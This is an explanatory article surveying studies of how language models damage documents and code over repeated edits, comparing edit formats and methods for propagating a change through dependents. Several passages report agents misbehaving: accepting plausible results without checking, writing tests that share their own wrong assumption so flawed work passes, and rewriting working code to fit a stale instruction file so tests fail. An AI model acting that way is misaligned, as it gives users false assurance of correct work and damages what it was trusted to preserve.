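### Giving the model tools

Laban and colleagues found that all four models they tried with tools did worse than without them. In the main experiment, the model had no tools and wrote out every changed file in full, which seems an obvious source of errors. For comparison, they built a simple harness that let a model read, write and delete files and run Python programs. With the harness, GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3, GPT 5.2's from 66.1 to 63.4, GPT 5.1's from 60.5 to 52.1 and GPT 4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4.

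The harness helped the models in one way, by listing the extra files only by name. A model could leave them unopened, and GPT 5.4 read just 16% of them. But the models also made about 8 to 12 tool calls per edit and took in two to five times as many input tokens, and the team suggests that the longer context hurt accuracy. GPT 5.4's disadvantage was largest after the first round trip, at 5.1 points, and had shrunk to 3.2 by the end.

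This was the most disputed result in the study. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw) pointed out that the harness had no tool for replacing one string with another. A model that reads a file and then writes the whole file back is still copying all of it. The models could have used Python to make smaller changes, but GPT 5.4 made only 45% of its edits by running code alone and 49% by writing out files alone. GPT 4.1 made 10% of its edits by running code alone.

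Other commenters on Hacker News weren't sure that string replacement would have helped. A developer of coding agents doubted that it is more accurate than rewriting a file, and another commenter had found current models good at both. Neither gave figures. A third reported that Claude Code loses code comments when it moves part of a function to another file, which requires the model to reproduce the text whatever tool it uses.

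Willison's objection is strongest for small edits such as the change to `retention_days`, because a model can't accidentally rewrite a paragraph it never outputs. Splitting a ledger into categories means moving every entry, so a well-written program would help much more than a string-replacement tool. The researchers deliberately left out tasks that a short program could complete by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the model always had to use some judgement about the text.

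### How far this applies to ordinary editing

The main reason not to apply the 25% figure to everyday work is that the tasks are unusual. Most requests to an editor or an agent change a sentence, a number or a function, and few people reorganise an entire document 20 times. When most edits are small and the tool limits what each one can change, the loss per edit should be much lower. The figure is more relevant to someone who repeatedly pastes a whole document into a chat window, asks for a change and uses the reply as the new version.

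In May 2026 Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified harness and limited human checking between steps, and puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, with less than 1% for Python. Microsoft adds that production systems can reduce such damage by verifying their work and using field-specific tools. That is plausible, but the clarification contains no measurements of such a system. Laban told IT Brew that the results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction".

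The lack of human checks probably makes a large difference. In practice, someone who found that the merged ledger had lost a category of expenses would restore the old version before going on. A reviewer who caught only the few largest drops could in principle prevent about four-fifths of the loss. It is unclear how many of them a reviewer would catch, because the stronger models mostly leave the entries in place and get their contents wrong.

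The study also didn't include people doing the same tasks. Some commenters on Hacker News guessed that people would do better, and others guessed that they would do worse. A bookkeeper who split and merged a ledger ten times by hand would surely make mistakes too, though most would use a spreadsheet's sort function. The results therefore show how far a document departs from its original, but not whether a human assistant would have kept it closer.

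The test favours the models in some ways. Its instructions are complete and precise, while real ones are often vague. A round trip also can't show whether the first of its two edits was good, since a model may split a ledger badly and still put it back together.

The newest of the 19 models is from March 2026, so the scores don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or anything else from the second half of the year. If the improvement between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 has continued, current models should lose considerably less, but measuring how much less would require running the test again.

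More recent benchmarks look at damage in ordinary office files. *WordInferBench* (2026) tests edits to Word documents and grades the requested change separately from everything else. A document passes the preservation check only if the evaluator finds no difference in any of the other objects it compares, which is stricter than a similarity score. *DocOps* (2026) covers spreadsheets, slides, text documents and PDFs, and reports agents that complete local edits but lose track of the state of the whole document. It also reports agents that accept plausible results without checking the underlying calculations or structure. *WordEval* (2026), another Word benchmark, warns that good scores on its single edits may not carry over to long jobs.

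### Revising a report after feedback

Reports go through a different kind of repeated editing, in which a reader asks for changes and the writer produces a new version. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. The five were OpenAI's deep research agent based on o4-mini, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and three agents with open harnesses.

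For each research question, experts listed the points that a good report should cover. A language model graded each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered in the agent's report. The researchers then gave the agent simulated feedback, for example that the report had left out one of these points, and graded the new version in the same way. The break rate is the share of previously covered points whose grade went down.

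The agents did what the feedback asked about 90% of the time or more in nearly every case. But when the feedback asked for new or corrected content, they also broke an average of 31% of the points they had already covered. When it asked for formatting changes, which shouldn't affect the content, they broke 21%. When the agents only had to reflect on their report and revise it, they broke about 13%.

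This damage is enough to make a report worse overall. Suppose a report fully covers 12 of 20 equally important points and the reader asks for one more. The agent adds it, but 31% of the 12, or nearly four, drop to partial coverage. If partial coverage counts as half, the report gains one point but loses almost two. In the experiment, four of the five agents had lower coverage on all three sets of questions after such a request, by as much as 11.5 percentage points. The fifth, DR Tulu, an open model trained to write reports, gained on two of the three.

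The measured break rate is probably somewhat too high, because a language model that grades inconsistently between full and partial credit would record some breaks even in an unchanged report. But the lowest rate in the experiment was only 8.5%, for an agent that did revise its report, so inconsistent grading is unlikely to explain most of a 31% rate.

Citations suffered too. After Sonar had reflected on its report, it returned a version with no citations at all in 68% of cases.

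Chen and colleagues continued the process to a fourth version with 75 of the questions. By then, all five agents were still breaking roughly 20% to 30% of covered points at each revision, and they also undid earlier corrections. Sonar satisfied 90% of the requests after the first revision, but by the fourth version only 66% of all the requests made so far were still satisfied, even though the earlier feedback remained in its context. When the agents received several corrections at once instead of one, they had a higher rate of improvement and broke fewer points, which is a reason to collect comments and send them together.

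The team tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. When GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, the break rate for content requests roughly halved. When a separate Qwen3 model that was good at following instructions made the revision instead, the rate fell from 29.6% to 10.7% for OpenAI's agent and from 25.6% to 9.5% for DR Tulu. Neither remedy helped much with formatting requests, and citations in OpenAI's reports continued to get worse. The remaining damage is large for a document that has to stay consistent, and Chen and colleagues conclude that such fixes are insufficient. But the Qwen3 model cut the break rate by almost two-thirds without any retraining, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how these agents approach a revision.

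These agents used small or older models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and their designers optimised them for research more than for careful editing. The rates are probably higher than they would be for a current agent that edits a report in place.

Fiction has been studied less. It is one of the 52 domains in DELEGATE-52, and Laban and colleagues list it among the natural-language documents that models handle worse than code. But no document in the main benchmark exceeds 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which is the length of a short story or a chapter. In a novel, the characters, dates and plot have to stay consistent over more than twenty times that length.

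### Wording that shifts in one direction

Prose can also change in meaning without losing any facts that a program could count. An early study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), had models repeatedly translate text into another language and back. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B translated an English news article to and from Thai, and the content became more distorted with each round. Chains with more languages and models distorted text faster. Restrictive prompts and a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduced the distortion.

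*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that when a model paraphrased a medical passage up to five times, each time working from its own last version, a growing share of the results expressed more certainty than the original. These changes mostly go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many edits. The study doesn't attribute them to randomness in word choice, so lowering the model's temperature may not help.

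The privacy policy's "We may keep logs longer if a court orders it" is one such sentence. If a model that polishes the paragraph every few months changes "may keep" to "keep", the policy will still mention logs, courts and 45 days, but the company will be committed to something that was only a possibility.

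## Ways for a model to write an edit

A model can change a 30 in a file to 45 by outputting either the whole file again or a short instruction that the harness carries out. The choice affects how much text can change by accident, and whether a mistake stops the edit or goes into the file unnoticed.

Suppose the company's configuration file has grown to 500 lines, or about 5,000 tokens. Lines 211 to 214 are now:

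```
activity_logs:
  retention_days: 30
error_logs:
  retention_days: 30
```

The officer wants 45 days for activity logs only. The table shows what a model would output in each format, with rough lengths.

| Format | What the model outputs | Tokens | What can change by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | All 500 lines, with 45 in line 212 | 5,000 | The whole file |
| Search and replace | Lines 211 and 212 as they are, then the same two lines with 45 | 40 | The lines it quotes |
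| Unified diff | Line 212 after a minus sign, the new line after a plus sign, three unchanged lines on each side, and a header with line numbers | 90 | The lines it marks |
| Line number | "Replace line 212 with `retention_days: 45`" | 20 | One line, possibly the wrong one |
| Line hash | The same, with a short code that identifies the old line | 25 | One line |
| Script | A command that substitutes 45 for 30 between `activity_logs` and `error_logs` | 40 | Everything the pattern matches |
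| Structural operation | "Set `activity_logs.retention_days` to 45" | 15 | The named setting |
| Sketch for a second model | "Under `activity_logs`, make it 45 days" | 15, plus the second model's output | Up to the whole file |

### How length adds to the risk

If a model copies each token correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it copies n tokens without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99.99% accuracy per token, this gives

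0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61 for a 5,000-token rewrite

0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995 for a 50-token edit

So the rewrite would be flawless about 61% of the time and the short edit about 99.5%. The 99.99% is an invented figure, and real errors are not independent, since a model that skips one row of a table may well skip the next. The calculation shows how much more text a rewrite exposes to error, but it can't predict how often a particular model will damage a file.

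Most requests concern a small part of a file. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected editing requests from 458 programmers working on their own code. The median programmer highlighted 138 tokens, in files that typically had about 4,500. Rewriting the whole file therefore produces about 33 times as much text as the programmer selected. EDIT-Bench doesn't compare edit formats, because all 40 models had to regenerate the entire file. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.8% of the problems.

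Errors in a full rewrite nearly always go unreported, because the harness saves whatever the model outputs and cannot distinguish a line the model dropped by accident from one it meant to delete. Some models also abbreviate, writing a comment such as "rest of the file unchanged" in place of the text. If the harness saves that comment, it deletes the text that the comment replaced.

### No match, or two

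With strict checks like Claude Code's, search and replace returns an error if the quoted text is missing or appears more than once. If the model had quoted only `retention_days: 30`, the tool would have found it in lines 212 and 214 and rejected the edit. *AT-AT* (2026), a project that improves tool descriptions using logs of agents' work, reworded the instructions for the coding agent OpenCode to explain that the model should then either quote more of the surrounding text or set an option that replaces every match. Here, replacing every match would also change the setting for error logs.

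Other tools change the first match for the quoted text. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), which tests models on app code, used this rule and warns that it can silently edit the wrong place. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) took 97 documents and functions with known correct revisions and had a program write the edits in each format, which ruled out mistakes by a model. Search and replace produced the wrong result in 11 cases, always because the quoted text occurred more than once and the tool changed the first occurrence. Six of these were among the 31 prose documents. A check that the quoted text was unique would have reported an error in all 11 cases.

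Many harnesses try to apply edits even when they don't exactly match the existing text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that tries nine matching methods in turn, some of which accept text that is only roughly similar. Google's Gemini CLI asks a model to repair the edit if its other attempts fail. Each method makes visible failures rarer but risks changing a passage that only resembles the right one. Mistral Vibe replaced approximate matching with exact matching between April and July.

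Exact matching may cause few failures that looser matching would prevent. nwyin's *Hashline vs Replace* examines 20 failed edits from a small test with three models. In about 11, the model had invented the old text, and in about eight it had included line numbers in the quotation. Only one had a stray space at the end of a line. The harness's approximate matching fixed none of the 20.

A unified diff also quotes the old text, so a strict tool rejects it when the quotation is wrong. Its line numbers help distinguish repeated passages. But if a tool applies the diff all at once, one bad section causes it to reject every change, whereas search-and-replace edits succeed or fail separately.

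### Line numbers and hashes

An edit that gives only a line number will apply to any file with that many lines, even if the number is wrong. If a model is off by one and replaces line 213, it deletes the heading `error_logs:` and leaves the old value of 30 in place. A correct number also becomes wrong once someone inserts a line above it.

In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu randomly shifted the line references in 482 correct edits, each by at most one line. Only 15% of the edits still gave exactly the right result. Each edit rebuilt the whole document from numbered ranges, so it contained several numbers that could be wrong. An edit that replaces one line would be less fragile.

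Line numbers are also hard for models to produce. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each format and averaged the results of five Python tests. The model that rewrote the code in full solved 57.1% of tasks. Models that located changes by line number solved between 14.1% and 37.7%, and the best of these had the help of line numbers printed beside the code. A model that located changes by quoting at least three lines of context solved 54.4%.

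Line-number patches almost always applied, because the tool didn't compare them with the file, but an automatic code checker then found extensive damage. Patches that quoted text failed to apply more often, usually because the quoted text appeared more than once in the file, but the harness could detect those failures.

Line hashes help catch edits to the wrong line. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, @_can1357, 2026) describes the method. When the model reads a file, the harness puts a short code calculated from each line's contents beside its number, as in `212:a3`. To change the line, the model has to give both the number and the code. If it gives the code for line 212 with the number 213, the harness rejects the edit. The check also catches many edits to lines that have changed since the model read them. But if lines 212 and 214 have the same contents, they have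 the same code, so the check can't catch a model that confuses them.

### Scripts and named parts

A script is useful when the same change has to happen in many places, because its length doesn't grow with the number of places. But a script that replaces every 30 with 45 would also change port 3000 to 4500. A script whose pattern matches nothing may fail silently, since common commands such as `sed` finish without an error in that case. A script can guard against both problems by counting its replacements and stopping if the number isn't the expected one.

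Structural operations refer by name or position to a part of the document, such as a setting, a spreadsheet cell, a text box on a slide or a function in a program. The tool reports an error if that part doesn't exist. But a cell address has the same weakness as a line number. If the model writes B8 instead of B7, the address is still valid and the tool will overwrite the wrong cell.

For code, the tool can use a syntax tree, a nested description of a program's classes, functions and statements. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents name a function and then insert code after it, replace it or remove it. The tool rejects any edit that would leave the file with invalid syntax. In one example, removing a function took about two lines of output, compared with about 44 when the agent had to quote the function.

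The team tested six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues in Python projects. The three most capable models made 76% to 88% fewer editing errors per task and solved 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points more issues. The share of issues GPT-5-nano solved rose from 19.6% to 40.4%, largely because the number of cases where it returned no patch fell from 233 to 36. Some of the improvement came from a new reading tool. Removing that tool lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 5.2 points, while removing the new editing tool lowered it by only 1.4 points but raised costs by 38.7%.

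Prose has fewer named parts than code. A tool can address a heading or a numbered paragraph, but individual sentences have no names, so quoting a sentence is usually the safest way to show which one to change.

### Handing the edit to a second model

The main model can also describe the change and leave the formatting to another model. According to Bölük, the code editor Cursor trained a 70-billion-parameter model just to merge draft edits into files. In *SWE-Edit*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write an instruction in plain language and GPT-5-mini turn it into a search-and-replace edit or a full rewrite. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of edits without formatting errors rose from 93.4% to 96.1%, and the share of issues solved rose from 69.9% to 71.3%. The cost rose by 10%, partly because the main agent looked at more code before asking for an edit.

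Other main models gained more in reliability. With the second editor and another model that selected which code to show, Kimi K2's rate of well-formed edits rose from 75.6% to 93.9%, but the share of the test's 100 issues it solved rose by only 2.7 points. A well-formed edit can still be wrong. If the main model's instruction is "45 days for logs" and doesn't name the block, the editor may change the block for error logs and report success. If the editor rewrites the file, it could again change any line by mistake, and the main model can't detect those changes unless the harness shows it a diff.

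### What the comparisons found

The coding tool Aider provided early evidence that edit formats matter. Bölük cites its benchmarks, in which changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5 scored 19% with the same format because it couldn't reliably write valid diffs. Aider now has 13 edit formats and chooses among them by model, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026).

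Those scores depend on both working out what to change and writing the edit. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) isolates the writing by giving models the old and new versions of a file and asking only for the edit between them. It uses 1,000 real changes in five programming languages. The table shows how often applying the edit produced exactly the new version, ignoring blank lines.

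| Model | Unified diff | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT 4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT 4.1-nano | 50% | 7% |

Search and replace worked better for every model tested except the smallest OpenAI model. Aider, which Glukhov and colleagues also cite, reported higher scores after switching from search and replace to unified diffs. The two results may not conflict, because Aider was testing an older model on whole coding tasks and was partly trying to reduce unhelpful answers.

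A model's familiarity with a format also matters. OpenAI trained GPT 4.1 on its own patch format, and when a prompt asked for a unified diff without describing the format, the model used OpenAI's format more than half the time. Replacing the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL cut its score to 8%. All the models in this test answered without extended reasoning, so the gaps between formats may be smaller for current models.

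Bölük compared line hashes with search and replace and with a patch format like the one in Codex. Sixteen models attempted 180 tasks three times in each format. Each task was to fix a small bug inserted into a file from React, a web programming library. Patches did worst for nearly every model, and hashes matched or beat search and replace for most. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with patches and 68.3% with hashes, but that difference reflects its trouble with an unfamiliar patch format more than the value of hashes.

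When nwyin compared hashes with search and replace on three models, with 20 tasks in each of three languages, the advantage of hashes disappeared. In Python, the models solved 50 of 60 tasks with search and replace and 41 with hashes. In TypeScript, they solved 48 with each format, and in Rust, 45 with search and replace and 47 with hashes. The samples are small, with one attempt per task, but results differed more between models than between formats. Strict search and replace is a reasonable default for small edits, unless the model's developer trained it on another format.

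### Training models to edit

Several projects in 2026 trained models to edit instead of only changing the editing tool. Cheng and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model did better when each change replaced a complete function, solving 57.3% of tasks, about the same as with full rewrites. They then trained it to choose whichever of these two formats would be shorter, which it did correctly more than 90% of the time. On 80 longer tasks, it solved 40.7% with an average of 482 tokens, compared with 39.8% and 648 tokens for full rewrites.

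Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach the small Qwen3-8B model to edit. The model could either search and replace or rewrite the text in full. The share of edits that GPT-4.1 judged correct rose from 56.0% to 68.4%. A version limited to search and replace reached 67.0%, so most of the gain came from practice at editing rather than from the choice of format.

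A more radical approach is for the model not to retype unchanged text. In *Copy-as-Decode*, the model would output "copy lines 1 to 211", then the new line 212, then "copy lines 213 to 500", and software would fill in the copied lines. The wording of those lines couldn't change, although a wrong range could still drop or repeat a line. The difficulty so far has been choosing the ranges. After training on at most 385 examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got only 12% to 17% of Python repairs exactly right.

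In *Causal Edit Serialization*, Robinson (2026) trained models to point directly at positions in the text, with separate operations for moving and copying passages. About 90% of the largest model's edits were valid, but only 5% restored a damaged passage exactly. Comparable models that wrote positions as ordinary numbers produced no valid edits. These models are small and experimental, but the result is further evidence that counting positions is a poor way for a language model to specify where an edit belongs.

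### When to rewrite, and when to use a command

A rewrite suits a new file, a very short one, or one where most lines must change. If the officer wants the whole privacy policy in plainer language, search and replace would make the model quote nearly every old sentence as well as write the new one. For the short Python functions in *Copy-as-Decode*, a correct rewrite averaged 54 tokens and a unified diff 55. Bölük quotes Cursor's finding that full rewrites beat Aider-style diffs for files under 400 lines. In a longer file, the model can rewrite one paragraph or function and leave the rest alone. Whoever requested the rewrite should still read a diff of the result, because a rewrite can omit a line without causing an error.

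Moving text is different because the words should stay exactly the same. Suppose the help page has grown to 10,000 tokens and the officer wants the second half in a separate file. With search and replace, the model has to output 5,000 tokens to create the new file and quote the same 5,000 again to delete them from the old one. If it misquotes the text it is deleting, the edit fails because the text doesn't match. But a copying mistake in the new file raises no error, and the deletion then removes the correct copy.

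A command avoids both. To move or rename a whole file, the model only has to output the old and new names. To split one, it can have a short script write each range of lines to its own file, without any of the text passing through the model. The ranges may still be wrong, but the script can easily test them by joining the pieces and checking that they match the original exactly before deleting it.

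## Carrying one change through everything that depends on it

An editing tool can change the right line and still leave the document or codebase inconsistent. After the officer's first request, the configuration file had 45 days and the help page still had thirty. The diff for that edit looks clean because it omits lines that should have changed but didn't.

Propagating a change requires updating every part that depends on it and leaving everything else alone. A search for the old value will find the dependents that repeat it, but not those that only follow from it. For example, a company that produces 2 GB of logs a day and keeps them for 30 days might budget for 60 GB of storage. If it extends the period to 45 days, the budget should rise to 90 GB, but a search for "30" would miss it because the budget lists only the storage total.

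### A dataset that shrinks from 215 documents to 80

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests how well models propagate changes through scientific manuscripts. In one test item, a dataset's size changes from 215 documents to 80. The manuscript also calls the dataset "medium-scale", describes it as "neither tiny nor sprawling" and mentions a setup of "a few hundred items". A model that only replaces 215 with 80 has made a correct edit, but it has left "a few hundred items" in the text, which is now wrong.

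To grade such edits, Kruthof needed to know every sentence that should change, so a program starts with a fact graph, which links facts to one another and to the sentences that depend on them. In this item, the number of documents determines the size label, and each of these two facts has sentences that depend on it. The program generates a manuscript from the graph, and GPT-5 mini rewrites the sentences to sound more natural. The benchmark has 1,907 dependent sentences of four types.

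| Type of sentence | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 |
| Uses the standard label | "a medium-scale evaluation suite" | 226 |
| Uses a known paraphrase of the label | "of intermediate scope" | 168 |
| Describes the fact freely | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 274 |

Local Edit Success measures how often the model put the new value into sentences that state the edited fact directly. Edit-Ripple Adherence is the share of dependent sentences that the model updated correctly. The Collateral Damage Rate is the share of unrelated sentences that it damaged. Without this third measure, a model could score well by rewriting everything.

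The models updated nearly all the numbers and standard labels. The 461 hard cases were the two kinds of paraphrase, plus a few similar sentences that the edit should remove. On these, five systems had adherence scores from 0.148 to 0.705. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, and when it failed, it mostly returned the sentence unchanged. A typical manuscript had four hard cases. If errors were independent, Opus would get all four right in about a quarter of such manuscripts (0.705⁴ ≈ 0.25).

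An overall average would hide this problem. Most dependent sentences repeat the number or its label, so on a version of the test that mixed all four types, a simple find-and-replace program scored 0.75 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.904.

### Why planning first made it worse

Asking Opus to write a short plan before revising the manuscript lowered its score on the hard cases from 0.705 to 0.555. With a plan, it fixed 34 paraphrases that it had missed when editing directly, but missed 106 that it had fixed without one. GPT-5 mini also did worse on paraphrases with a plan. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have omitted sentences, made the model too cautious or taken up space in the context, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

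In the experiment on revising reports described earlier, by contrast, a plan roughly halved the damage to existing content. Both results would make sense if a plan discourages the model from changing anything the plan doesn't list. That would protect unrelated text but also leave a dependent sentence unchanged if the plan omitted it.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The scores rely heavily on another model's judgement. String matching confirmed only 30 of Opus's 325 successes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the other 295 as valid paraphrases. This calls for some caution because Sonnet comes from the same company as the winning model. However, a Llama model used as a second judge ranked the systems it regraded in the same order, and Sonnet agreed closely with an independent human rater in a 64-item pilot. The scoring also gave Opus no credit for 17 sentences it correctly removed. Counting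 them would raise its score to about 0.74.

The manuscripts are synthetic, and real authors may express such dependencies differently. To check whether such dependencies occur outside the benchmark, Kruthof had GPT-5 mini examine 199 recent papers on language-processing benchmarks and datasets. It classified 74 of them (37.2%) as containing a qualitative claim that depends on a number. This count relies on a model's classification and doesn't show how often authors leave such claims out of date, but it suggests that editors will encounter them regularly.

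### What compilers find and what escapes them

Code has better tools for finding explicit dependents. If a programmer adds a required input to a function, a compiler or type checker can report every call that no longer fits. A reference search can list the function's uses before the edit. Bui reports that OpenDev's reference search groups calls, imports and type annotations by file so that the agent can judge a change's impact before making it.

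Compiler feedback can greatly improve a model's changes to code. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. When GPT-5 mini received compiler errors on Java tasks, the share of its changes that compiled rose from 12% to 88%, and the share that passed all checks from 20% to 85%. The samples were small and unequal (75 tasks without feedback and 33 with it). On Python tasks, automatic diagnostics raised another model's pass rate by only 2 to 5 points.

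Some broken dependencies cause no compiler error. In one Python task, an agent had to add an optional `log` setting to a function and pass it through the code that used the function. It changed the function correctly but missed two callers. Because the setting was optional, the old calls were still valid, and only the tests exposed the omission. Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues pointed out in *CodePlan* (2023) that the build also succeeds when a function's result changes from true to false, because the type stays the same, but every caller may now behave differently.

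Compilers miss duplicated constants for a similar reason. If programmers have typed 30 in eleven places, a compiler treats them as eleven unrelated numbers. Compilers also commonly miss references made through text labels, or string keys. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) describes monitoring alerts, defined in a separate configuration file, that refer to a measurement by name. If a software update renames the measurement, the alert matches nothing and never fires, and the company receives no error.

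Compilers also don't check comments, documentation or unwritten assumptions. Suppose a monthly report in the example company counts activity over the previous 30 days, and nobody has written down that it needs 30 days of logs. Raising the log retention period to 45 days wouldn't affect the report, but lowering it to 14 would make it omit more than half the month.

A project's history can reveal some of these connections. *Caprese* (2026) looks for files that people have repeatedly changed together, as well as connections that appear when the program runs. It reports that the history revealed links that running the program did not, which came from duplicated code, shared names and external resources. But files can change together by coincidence, or because of a connection that no longer exists, so the results are only candidates.

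### Planning edits over a dependency graph

A program can use a map of what depends on what to select where the model should edit next. CodePlan, an early system of this kind, built a graph of which pieces of code call, import or inherit from others, and kept a list of pending edits. After each edit by the model, it checked what had changed. If a function now returned a different type of result, for example, it added the function's callers to the list. Those edits could affect other callers, so CodePlan continued until the list was empty and then ran the build or type checks.

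For each edit, the model received the code to edit, related code and the earlier edits that had made this one necessary. With GPT-4, Bairi and colleagues got five of six projects to pass their checks, with changes spanning 2 to 97 files. Comparison systems that only responded to build or type errors got none to pass. Errors may also point to the wrong place. If an edit changes a method so that it no longer matches the version in the parent class, the compiler reports the error at the edited method, and the easiest way to remove it is to undo the edit.

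Documents need a different graph because most of their dependencies aren't explicit. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to identify direct references, such as "Figure 2", and passages that readers need to read to understand other passages. It also adds links for the document's structure and related topics. Before an edit, it follows these links in both directions and selects the most important passages for the context. After the edit, it checks references and terms and updates the graph.

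Across six models, 76% of edits met the consistency criteria with this method, compared with 56% when the model was given the whole document. The comparison may favour the graph, because the whole-document method could change only the section named in the request. That method also used an average of just 1,822 tokens per edit, so most of the documents must have been short. A graph made by a model can also omit links, and an omitted link hides a dependent just as a failed search does.

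Seedat uses a toy payment system to illustrate the trade-off between missing dependents and flagging too many. Following dependency links found 79% of the affected items, and 93% of the suggestions were right. Also looking for items with similar meaning found every affected item, but only 45% of the suggestions were right. The test had only five changes and 13 items in total, so the exact figures mean little, but they show why someone has to review a broad list of possible dependents before an agent edits everything on it.

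### Code changes that stop partway

Agents often make the central change but miss other files that need to change with it. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 170 refactoring tasks from real projects, in which the accepted changes modified an average of 11.5 source files. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 41.2%. The team looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which changed about the right number of files in small tasks but too few in large ones. They often edited the core files correctly but left other calls, documentation, configuration or test data unchanged.

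In the RefactorPlatform study, 50.9% of the 112 failures on Python tasks were partly completed changes, missing imports or broken references. One model, qwen3.6-flash, did better with more detailed requests. It passed 73% of tasks when told what to change, where and how, 64% when told only what and where, and 48% when given only a vague description of the change.

The problem also occurs when a change spans several projects. In *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Codex with GPT-5.6-sol completed 42.5% of 120 tasks, but in 83.3% of them it finished at least one of the affected projects. In one failure, the agent was supposed to add a feature to the software company Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby tools, but added it only to the Go version.

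In 41 of its 69 failed tasks, GPT-5.6-sol made substantial changes to every required project but got something wrong. It missed part of the necessary work in 26, so better searching would not fix most of its failures. In one of the 41, the sender and receiver it wrote exchanged an error's name as plain text, when the task required structured information. The agent wrote its tests with the same assumption, so the sender, receiver and tests were consistent with one another and the tests passed.

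People also leave changes unfinished. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) pairs changes that introduced bugs in open-source projects with the later fixes, and counts a change as incomplete if the fix touched additional files. By this definition, 45.6% of these changes were incomplete, and about half of those lacked only one file. A fix can touch a new file for other reasons, so this doesn't mean people forget something in nearly half of all edits, but missing a single file is clearly a common omission.

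### When code and documentation disagree

Documentation can become wrong without being edited, most obviously when a function it describes gets a new name or new inputs. *DocSync* (2026) describes it as more dangerous when a function's behaviour changes but its name and inputs stay the same, because the old instructions still look valid.

Coding agents often change code without changing any documentation. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents made between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code or configuration but no documentation file. The share ranged from 48% for Claude Code to 73% for Devin.

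The 63.2% may include internal changes that needed no new documentation, and the study did not count comments inside code files. It also has no human baseline. But the gaps tended to persist. When an agent changed a code file without touching documentation, a later pull request changed that file and some documentation within 90 days in 24% of cases. The figure was 48% when the original change had included documentation.

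*READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that looks for statements in documentation that a code change has made false. It first discards changes that are unlikely to affect the documentation. One agent then compares the documentation with the project's code, while another compares it with outside facts, such as the features of a library. A model filters their reports, and an agent writes the corrections.

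In 6,000 recent changes to six large projects, the system found 244 real errors and correctly repaired 217 of them, for less than a cent per change. One report in four was a false alarm. The team didn't count the errors the system missed, so 244 is a minimum. Still, that is only about four errors per 100 changes, which suggests many changes without new documentation didn't need any.

One of the errors was in a guide for Linux. Programmers had renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, but the guide still gave the old name. Elsewhere, the guide correctly used `mmap()` for a general operation, so replacing every occurrence of `mmap` would have introduced a new error.

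Outdated documentation can also lead an agent to damage good code. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) created 40 Python projects whose instruction files specified conventions that differed from those in the existing code. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

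Xu and Wu attribute this to training that gives instructions priority over text an agent reads through a tool. When they added a sentence to the user's instructions giving existing code precedence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and all the tests passed. This rule is useful when the code is known to be right, as it always was in this experiment. It would be a bad rule for the retention period if the configuration file contained a mistake and the privacy policy had the approved number, so someone has to decide which source is authoritative for each kind of fact.

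### Changing 30 days to 45

For the example folder, a reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. **List the dependents before editing.** In addition to the earlier searches for `retention_days`, "30" and "thirty", the agent looks for "month" and for the same period in other units, such as 720 hours or 2,592,000 seconds. It then reads the relevant documents and asks which statements would be false if the company kept activity logs for 45 days. The project history may suggest further files. For each match, the agent notes whether to change it, leave it or ask the officer. The separate setting for error logs should stay at 30, and so should an entry in the project's history recording the old period.

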